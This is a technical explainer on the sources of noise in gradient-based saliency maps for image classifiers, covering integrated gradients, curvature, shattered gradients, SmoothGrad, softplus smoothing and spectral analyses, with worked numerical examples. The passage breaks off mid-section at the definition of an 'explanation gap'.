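# Why gradient-based saliency maps are noisy: saturation, curvature, baseline choice and numerical integration error

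## Saliency maps, integrated gradients and the meanings of noise

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image for its importance to one output of a neural network. Engineers use these maps to find out what a classifier responds to. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that high accuracy can hide. The maps that take the least computation come from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives that a network's software computes in one backward pass. These maps are known to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background, right beside dark ones.

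Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, called gradient-based saliency maps "visually noisy" and noted that we can't know in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies or has a more superficial cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described the question as uncertain. It is difficult to settle partly because "noise" has several meanings in this literature, and a remedy for one kind can leave another unchanged.

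### The class score and its gradient

An image enters the network as a vector $x$ of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. For every class $c$ the last layer computes a real number $S_c(x)$, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

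Logits of 5, 2 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

A saliency map can explain the logit or the probability, and the choice matters because their gradients differ. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, write out the gradient of the probability:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla S_j\Big)$$

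With two classes this reduces to $p_1(1-p_1)(\nabla S_1-\nabla S_2)$. The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is 0.25 when the logits are equal and about 0.000045 when they are 10 and 0, so the probability gradient is close to zero when the prediction is confident. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives another reason to prefer logits: the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

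Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, give a small example of how credit is divided. A sigmoid maps the sum of two inputs to a value between 0 and 1. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, their method credits the active input with 0.5, the sigmoid's whole rise above its value when both inputs are 0. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although each active input's credit for the sum itself is 100 in both cases.

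Simonyan and colleagues arrived at the gradient map by way of a linear model. If $S_c(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates its score, and the slopes of that function are the partial derivatives at the image:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

A large entry marks a pixel whose slight change would move the score a lot.

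Displaying these signed numbers as an image requires further choices. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, summed the three absolute values. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the image can come out almost entirely black without a cap on the values. A cap at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this. These choices affect how speckled the map looks but don't change the derivatives.

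Speckled saliency maps still contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, with a network trained on labels but not object positions. Their result also depended partly on the colour segmentation they applied to the maps. The winning entry, which was trained on object positions, reached 29.9%.

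A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel went to zero. In a linear model, the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. As Smilkov and colleagues illustrate, the multiplication prevents the map from ever highlighting a black ball on a white background if black has the value 0. It can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, making the map look crisper than the underlying gradient.

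### Integrated gradients

A derivative at the input describes only the input's immediate surroundings. Where the score has already levelled off, a pixel that did much to raise it may have a derivative near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient over a whole series of images. The series starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal, and runs in a straight line to the input $x$. For a network output $F$, integrated gradients (IG) gives feature $i$ the attribution

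$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the integration path is the photograph brightening from black ($\alpha=0$) to full intensity ($\alpha=1$). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image among other common baselines. The 2017 paper defines $F$ as a probability, with values between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey use the logit, so two published IG maps may explain different outputs.

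The method's chief selling point is completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes three lines. Write $g(\alpha)=F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ for the output along the path and apply the chain rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
g'(\alpha)&=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\\
\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha&=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)\\
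\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha&=g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x')
\end{aligned}$$

Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and so have a kink at zero. The argument still holds if the path crosses kinks only at isolated points, because these don't affect the integral. But completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so adding 5 to one pixel's attribution and subtracting 5 from its neighbour's would still satisfy it.

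The function $F(x_1,x_2)=3x_1-2x_2+1$ has gradient $(3,-2)$ everywhere, so averaging the gradient along the path from baseline to input doesn't change it. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, IG gives attributions of $(6,-2)$, the same as gradient times input. They sum to 4, which matches the output's rise from 1 to 5. Moving the baseline to $(1,1)$ changes the IG attributions to $(3,0)$. The second feature's attribution is zero because the feature now has the same value at both ends of the path.

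The methods give different attributions when the function is curved. For $F=x_1x_2$ at the same input, with baseline $(0,0)$, the output is 2. The gradient at the input is $(1,2)$, so gradient times input gives $(2,2)$, which sums to twice the output. The two derivatives grow linearly from zero along the path and average $0.5$ and $1$, so IG gives $(1,1)$.

A bend does not necessarily alter the pattern of a map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a closed form for a model with a single layer, $F(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is any smooth activation function:

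$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-x'_j)}$$

The formula holds whenever the denominator is not zero. The activation function sets the total, and the fraction divides that total among the pixels using only the weights and pixel differences. In such a model, the shape of $H$ cannot make the map more speckled than the weights and images already make it.

The integral can't be solved by hand for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with an average over $m$ points, at $\alpha=1/m,\,2/m,\,\dots,\,1$. They report that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise users to check whether the attributions add up as completeness requires and to increase $m$ if they don't. With a single step and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

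### Five things that papers call noise

Saliency maps are called noisy because of speckle, which means large differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, slides a small grid of weights across the image and sums the products at each stop. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which the grid moves two pixels at a time. The image is 16 × 16 pixels, all of value 1, the 2 × 2 grid holds the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the score is the sum of all 64 outputs. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient is +1 at 192 pixels and −1 at the other 64, in a regular checkered pattern.

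That map is heavily speckled but correct. Its derivatives are exact, and every pixel affects the score. Because the function is linear, the gradient map is the same for every image. The pattern would vanish if the map showed absolute values, since all entries have magnitude 1.

Other authors, including Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, use "noise" to mean attribution on pixels unrelated to the predicted class. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* gives an early example, in which a classifier labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, yet most high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. This suggests that the pixels were irrelevant, but a gradient describes the effect of small changes and blacking out a region is a large one, so the two can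 disagree without either being wrong.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) overwrote the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch held no information about the labels, and a network trained on these images lost no significant accuracy. Its gradient maps were still nonzero on the patch, and Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful. A narrower reading is that the network's score may change slightly when the uninformative patch changes, in which case the nonzero derivative is correct.

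So calling a pixel "irrelevant" requires a standard of relevance. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road, where a score based on the car's outline would penalize a map for correctly marking the road as a cause of the label. This kind of noise can also be smooth rather than speckled. Suppose each of 1,000 sky pixels adds 0.002 times its brightness to the logit for "bird". The gradient map then shows an even grey across the sky, entirely off the bird, but it is accurate because a bright sky adds up to 2 to the logit.

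Instability under tiny input changes is a difference between two maps rather than a property of one. Let $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$, the rule that max-pooling layers apply to small blocks of values. At $(0.51,0.50)$ the gradient map is $(1,0)$. At $(0.50,0.51)$, a visually indistinguishable image, it is $(0,1)$. IG with a black baseline also flips, from $(0.51,0)$ to $(0,0.51)$, because each straight path stays on one side of the kink at $x_1=x_2$. Both IG maps satisfy completeness exactly, and neither puts weight on a pixel that did not contribute to its output.

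Numerical error arises when a finite sum approximates the integral. For the product $x_1x_2$ above, the exact attributions are $(1,1)$. Ten steps give $(1.1,1.1)$ and a hundred give $(1.01,1.01)$. The totals are 10% and 1% too high, but the error is the same for both features, so the map shows no speckle and the ranking doesn't change. In a network with many kinks, the errors may differ between features. The gradient map avoids this error because it involves no integral.

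Finally, networks trained the same way can have different gradient maps. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every image in the data. One training run ends with the score $2x_1$ and another with $2x_2$. The two networks make identical predictions on all the data, but their gradient maps are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, each exact and stable for its own network.

Woerl and colleagues measured this spread with 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, each trained from a different random start to between 87.4% and 89.1% validation accuracy on ten ImageNet classes. They computed the mean map and the standard deviation at every pixel, then divided the norm of the mean by the norm of the deviation. If training produced $2x_1$ or $2x_2$ with equal chance, this signal-to-noise ratio would be 1. The ResNet18 gradient maps averaged about 0.59, so the variation was 70% larger than the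 signal. Woerl and colleagues stress that whether this variation counts as error depends on the purpose. It is a problem for a doctor who wants to learn from a classifier which tissue features predict a tumour's growth, but an auditor who wants to know how one particular network reaches its outputs has no use for an average over 30 networks.

### How to measure it

The usual tool for measuring speckle is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves, from those that span the whole image to those that alternate between adjacent pixels. High-frequency content is the share of the map's variation in the finest waves. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) averages the wave amplitudes over 1,000 images and all directions, then fits a line to amplitude against frequency. A slope near zero indicates much more fine variation than a steeply negative one.

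Sensitivity to perturbation measures instability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of a map $\Phi$ as its largest change within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\|$$

Yeh and colleagues estimate this measure by random sampling. For the gradient map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(0.51,0.50)$, with $r=0.02$, it is about 1.41, which is more than the length of the map itself. A map that ignores its input scores zero, the best possible value, so they call the constant map the optimal but vacuous explanation.

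Insertion and deletion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, test whether the top-ranked pixels matter to the network. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, most important first, and tracks the class probability as it drops, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness, although tests on altered images cannot fully establish that a map is faithful.

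### The proposed causes

Kim and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers had built one attribution method after another on causes that nobody had rigorously verified. The list has grown since then:

- The speckle may be a true report. Smilkov and colleagues allowed in 2017 that pixels scattered seemingly at random could be central to the network's decision.
- Saturation, a flattening of the score, may leave important pixels with small derivatives.
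- Derivatives may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many randomly perturbed copies of an image, is a response to this idea.
- Irrelevant features may pass through the ReLU units because the network never filters them out, which is the hypothesis of Kim and colleagues.
- For IG in particular, Kapishnikov and colleagues collected three explanations from earlier work in 2021: high curvature of the output surface, the approximation of the integral by a Riemann sum (the finite sum above), and the choice of baseline.
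- To these they added their own, large and mutually correlated gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight path. Their method, Guided IG, bends the path to avoid them.
- Randomness in training leaves its mark on each network's map, according to Woerl and colleagues.
- Max-pooling and striding (moving a filter several pixels at a time) may write fine patterns into the gradient on its way back to the image, as Muzellec and colleagues propose.
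- The network may itself rely on high-frequency information, the view of *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025). *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) points instead to the operation of taking a gradient, which favours some frequencies over others.
- The training objective may be responsible. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the noisy maps of ordinary training with the sparse ones that follow adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

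## Curvature and kinks in the decision function

If derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, a gradient map depends on the image's exact position in input space. Smilkov and colleagues offered evidence that these fluctuations cause the speckle. They took one pixel of one photograph and tracked its red, green and blue derivatives along a short line from the photograph to a copy with added random noise of standard deviation 0.01. The two ends looked identical, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed significantly, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient.

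### When a derivative holds only locally

The Hessian $H$ of a score is the table of its second derivatives, $H_{ij}=\partial^2 S_c/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. It gives the rate at which each derivative changes as each pixel changes. For a small change $\delta$ in the image,

$$\nabla S_c(x+\delta)\approx\nabla S_c(x)+H\delta$$

For $F=x_1+x_2+50(x_1-x_2)^2$, the gradient at $(0.50,0.50)$ is $(1,1)$, so the two pixels look equally important. At $(0.51,0.50)$ the gradient is $(2,0)$ and at $(0.50,0.51)$ it is $(0,2)$, although the output rises by only 0.015 in both cases. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 100 and its off-diagonal entries are −100, so changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the two partial derivatives by 1 in opposite directions.

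A change of 1 in the gradient would matter less if the gradient were 50 times as long. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore uses normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian relative to the size of the gradient, to bound the relative change in the gradient between nearby inputs. In the example, the normalised curvature is about 141 at the starting point, so a step of length 0.01 can change the gradient by up to 141% of its length. The step above changed it by 100%.

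Curvature alone does not produce speckle, as the single-layer model $F=H(w\cdot x)$ already showed for IG. The model's gradient map is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, where $H$ is now the activation function. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* bounds the change in this map between two images $x$ and $x'$ by

$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

The corresponding bound for IG also includes the slope of the activation and grows with the distance to the baseline. But only the factor $H'$ varies with the image, so the pattern of the gradient map stays fixed. The pattern can change only if the score combines parts that weight the pixels differently, such as $x_1+x_2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$ above.

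In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, because the gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps only at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off. Suppose a score rises by 2 as a pixel goes from black (0) to white (1), with an added zigzag that alternately climbs and drops by 0.01 over every 0.002 of brightness. The slope is then always either 7 or −3, although it averages 2. The grey levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so the slope switches about twice between one level and the next. If two neighbouring pixels both behave this way, one may be on a climbing segment and the other on a dropping one, and the map then shows 7 beside −3 for two pixels that matter equally.

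Many recent networks have no kinks because their activation functions are smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists ViT-Base and DeiT3, which use GELU, and EVA-02 and EfficientNet, which use SiLU. The gradients of these networks change continuously but can still change quickly.

### A small ripple with a large derivative

A sine wave in place of the zigzag gives exact numbers. Let one pixel contribute

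$$S(x)=2x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad S'(x)=2+10\cos(1000x)$$

The straight part adds 2 to the score between black and white, while the ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01 in either direction. But the derivative ranges from −8 to 12, because differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, here $0.01\times1000=10$. A ripple so small that it changes almost no predictions can therefore dominate the gradient.

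Averaging over nearby brightness values removes most of it. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\omega(x+\varepsilon))\big]=e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\cos(\omega x)$$

With $\sigma=0.003$ and $\omega=1000$ the factor is $e^{-4.5}\approx0.011$. The ripple now moves the derivative by at most about 0.11, and the slope of 2 is unchanged.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour built a general account on this in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, one of two papers on the subject that Mehrpanah and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm posted in August 2025. They write the network's output $f$ as a sum of waves in the pixel values. If $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$, and $\hat p(\omega)$ is the Fourier transform of the noise distribution, the averaged gradient is

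$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla f(\tilde x)\big]=\int i2\pi\omega\,\hat f(\omega)\,\hat p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The factor $\omega$ comes from differentiation and amplifies high frequencies. This amplification is the spectral bias of the gradient. The factor $\hat p(\omega)$ shrinks towards zero at high frequencies. Together they form a band-pass filter, which suppresses frequencies below and above a middle range.

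For the sine-wave example, the combined factor is $\omega e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which peaks at $\omega=1/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.003$, ripples of height 0.01 at frequencies 10, 333 and 1000 change the averaged derivative by up to 0.10, 2.0 and 0.11 respectively. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore change which pixel ranks higher. A pixel with the frequency-1000 ripple and no underlying slope can have a derivative of 10, which ranks it above a pixel with a steady slope of 2. After smoothing, its derivative is at most 0.11, so it ranks below that pixel.

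Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour give a similar band-pass formula for a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them. The formula wrongly predicts that noise with $\sigma=0.003$ would almost completely suppress a pure ripple. The average of $(10\cos(1000x))^2$ over such noise is about 50, because squares can't cancel. Squaring still improved SmoothGrad's deletion score on ImageNet in their tests, from 0.179 to 0.157, though the formula does not explain the improvement.

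### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad applies this averaging to the whole image at once. Smilkov and colleagues define it as

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov et al. found that SmoothGrad usually worked well with a noise $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They had no ground truth, so they compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and judged the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than gradient or IG maps.

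As the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad approaches the exact gradient of a blurred score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla S_\sigma(x),\qquad S_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The blurred score has no kinks, even if the network does. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* notes that if the network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gradient of the blurred score changes by at most a constant times $L/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore halves this limit.

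Averaging over a finite sample adds noise. In the sine-wave example, the sampled derivatives have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the mean of 50 samples has a random error of about 1.0. This is nine times the 0.11 that would remain with infinitely many samples, and reducing the random error to 0.11 would take about 4,000 samples. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) address this trade-off between precision and computing time in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. They compute the expected derivatives through the network's layers and treat only the nonlinear parts specially, which makes the method more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad.

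SmoothGrad's cleaner maps don't prove that tiny fluctuations cause the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues presented this explanation as a conjecture and allowed that random noise might instead affect different textures differently. They also recommend much larger noise than they used to show the derivatives fluctuating. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the noise they used to show the fluctuations along a line.

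### Shattered gradients

Theory gives reason to expect unstable gradients in deep ReLU networks, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built random networks with a single numerical input and 200 ReLU units per layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

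They explain this by counting paths through the network. A ReLU network's derivative is a sum over all paths from input to output on which every unit is active, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that an input activates half the units in each layer and that two inputs share a quarter. After $L$ layers a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is active for one input and $(1/4)^L$ for both. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, so only shared paths make the two derivatives similar. The correlation is

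$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

It is 0.25 after two layers, about 0.001 after ten and 0.00000006 after 24.

Gradients lose correlation much more slowly in residual networks, which have skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In the simplest version, the correlation at depth $L$ is $(3/4)^L$, which is still only about 0.001 at 24 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over a batch of images, slows the decay further, so that the correlation falls roughly as one over the square root of the depth. If each layer's own contribution is also scaled to a tenth, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 at 100 layers.

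They checked the pattern with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, gradients for different images lost their common structure quickly in plain networks and much more slowly in residual ones.

These results support Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture only indirectly. The analysis covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The two inputs in the theorem also need not be close. If they are nearly identical, they activate nearly the same units, so the assumption that only a quarter of the units are active for both does not hold. Finally, the correlation is between gradients at different images, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one map.

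### Curvature and manipulated maps

Trained networks can also have very different saliency maps for nearly identical images. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made almost invisible changes to a photograph of a dog until its saliency map matched that of a cat photograph. They found these changes by using gradient descent to minimize both the distance between the map and its target and the change in the network's output. They ran the procedure on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including the gradient map and IG, using VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

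Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends tightly, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays constant. In two dimensions, suppose the surface is a circle of radius 0.01, which has curvature $1/0.01=100$. Moving a quarter of the way round, a distance of 0.0157, turns the gradient, scaled to length 1, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. This moves all the importance from one pixel to the other.

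The general result is an upper bound. Let $h$ be the gradient map scaled to length 1, and let $d_g(p,p_0)$ be the distance along the surface between images $p$ and $p_0$. Then

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On the circle the first bound gives $100\times0.0157=1.57$, and the actual change is 1.41. The number $\beta$ belongs to softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

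$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit. With a small $\beta$, the slope changes gradually. As a unit's input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with $\beta=1$ rises only from 0.475 to 0.525.

To compute a saliency map, Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU in the trained network with softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, but they still use the original network for predictions. On manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. They prove that, for a one-layer network, the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they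 report only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps that are considerably less noisy than the gradient map.

The cleaner softplus maps are better evidence that curvature contributes to speckle than the manipulated images are. High curvature makes large changes in a saliency map possible but does not guarantee them. Dombrowski and colleagues searched for the worst case over hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas ordinary speckle appears without a search.

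### From ripples in brightness to speckle across the image

So far "frequency" has meant how fast the score oscillates as a pixel's brightness changes. Speckle involves a different frequency, how fast the map changes from one pixel to the next. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, the other August 2025 paper, by Mehrpanah, Gamba, Smith and Azizpour, tries to connect the two. Its main theorem, which the paper states informally and proves in an appendix, is that for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, a network whose output contains more fast waves in brightness has a gradient map with more fast waves in space.

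The proof treats the network as a kernel machine, which scores an image by its similarity to each training image:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Theory suggests that the kernel of a very wide ReLU network resembles the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|d|}$ for a difference $d$, which has a sharp tip at $d=0$. The Gaussian kernel, $e^{-d^2}$, has a rounded top. If an image is brighter than a training image by 0.05 at one pixel and darker by 0.05 at the next, the derivative of the Laplace kernel jumps from −0.95 at the first pixel to 0.95 at the second, while that of the Gaussian kernel only moves from −0.10 to 0.10. The sharp tip therefore produces a strong contrast between neighbouring pixels in the saliency map.

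This step works only because the proof applies the kernel to each pixel's difference separately. Kernels usually use the Euclidean distance between whole images. With that distance and the proof's single training image, both kernels give a map proportional to the difference between the training image and the input, so neither map is more speckled than the other. The proof also treats the image as a smooth curve, which rules out sharp edges, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues advise caution about the kernel theory. The theorem is a reason to try smoother activations, but experiments are needed to show that they work.

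### Networks trained with a smoothed ReLU

To measure the speckle, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues define the expected frequency of a map $e$, which is the average spatial frequency weighted by how much of the map's variation each frequency carries:

$$\mathrm{EF}(e)=\int\omega\,S_e(\omega)\,d\omega$$

$S_e$ is the map's power spectrum, averaged over all directions and scaled to sum to one. If half of a map's variation has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel and the other half 0.5, its expected frequency is 0.3. Before the transform, each value is replaced by its rank within the map. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating, but also gives tiny fluctuations among near-zero values more weight than they have in a normal display.

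They then trained plain convolutional networks that differed only in the $\beta$ of their softplus units. The four settings were Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two image sizes. They trained from ten random starts in each setting and stopped each run when validation accuracy reached 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 or 60% for Imagenette. In all four settings, the average expected frequency rose as $\beta$ increased and the units became more like ReLU.

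They also compared explanation methods, averaging over 1,000 images. The two plain networks in the table share an architecture and use Imagenette. ResNet50 is a residual network, and ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both use ImageNet. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Map | Plain network, ReLU | Plain network, softplus ($\beta=0.9$) | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
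|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |

Training with the smooth activation reduced the expected frequency of the gradient map by 48%, while applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network reduced it by 27%. IG didn't reduce it in the plain networks, even though it also averages gradients. Averaging along a single line removes only the ripples that the line crosses. For example, a ripple in the difference between two pixels remains if both pixels brighten together along the path.

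Since only the activation differed, the training experiment shows that the activation's smoothness affects how speckled the map is, at least in small networks that stop at modest accuracy. The accuracy caps are low compared with the 96.3% that the ordinarily trained network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reaches on Imagenette. When Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the trend persisted but was less clear, and the smoothest networks were less accurate. The experiment also doesn't show whether the smooth networks use different image features or use the same ones with less ripple in the score. They describe the cause as reliance on high-frequency information, which assumes that the features differ.

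Vision transformers don't fit the theory, which predicts a lower expected frequency with the smooth GELU than with ReLU. A ViT-B16 trained from scratch on Imagenette had an expected frequency of 0.248 with GELU and 0.239 with ReLU. Architecture seemed to matter more than the activation.

In the plain networks, batch normalisation made the maps considerably more speckled, and depth had little effect. Skip connections increased the speckle slightly. This doesn't contradict the finding by Balduzzi and colleagues that skip connections make gradients more alike across images, because their finding concerns untrained networks and the speckle result concerns neighbouring pixels in trained ones. Studies do disagree about the effect of adding noise to the training images. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps visibly cleaner, while Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found a negligible effect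 on the spectrum.

### Training for stable gradients

Adversarial training is another way to make a network less sensitive to small changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a Gaussian blur applied to the network's internal feature maps. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, or to 0.67 with the blur. This index is near 0 if all pixels have equal importance and near 1 if a few have nearly all of it. On Imagenette the gain was much smaller, from 0.51 to 0.53, or to 0.54 with the blur.

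These figures measure how concentrated a map's attributions are, not how speckled it is. Shuffling the map's pixels at random would leave its Gini index unchanged.

The same experiments measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's logits. Ordinary training gave the best value for both gradient and IG maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training made it worse, and the blur only partly reversed this. The networks with cleaner-looking maps were also less accurate. Accuracy on unaltered Imagenette pictures fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with the blur. Even so, the 65 participants in a human study rated the maps from the networks with the blur as more sufficient and trustworthy.

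A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. Serrurier (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reports that such networks have gradient maps with little noise, concentrated on the essential parts of the image. The Lipschitz limit can't explain this by itself, because it restricts the size of the gradient but not the function's curvature. For example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$ satisfies the limit, yet its derivative changes sign about every 0.003. Serrurier also trained the networks with a loss based on optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. He proves that with this loss the gradient points towards the nearest adversarial example, the closest altered image that changes the prediction.

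### Does smoothing explain a different function?

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of $S_\sigma$, and the softplus remedy gives the gradient of a network with different units. Neither is the network that the user asked about. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues make this objection precise with the explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradients of the original function $f$ and its smoothed substitute $\tilde f$, added up over the data:

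$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

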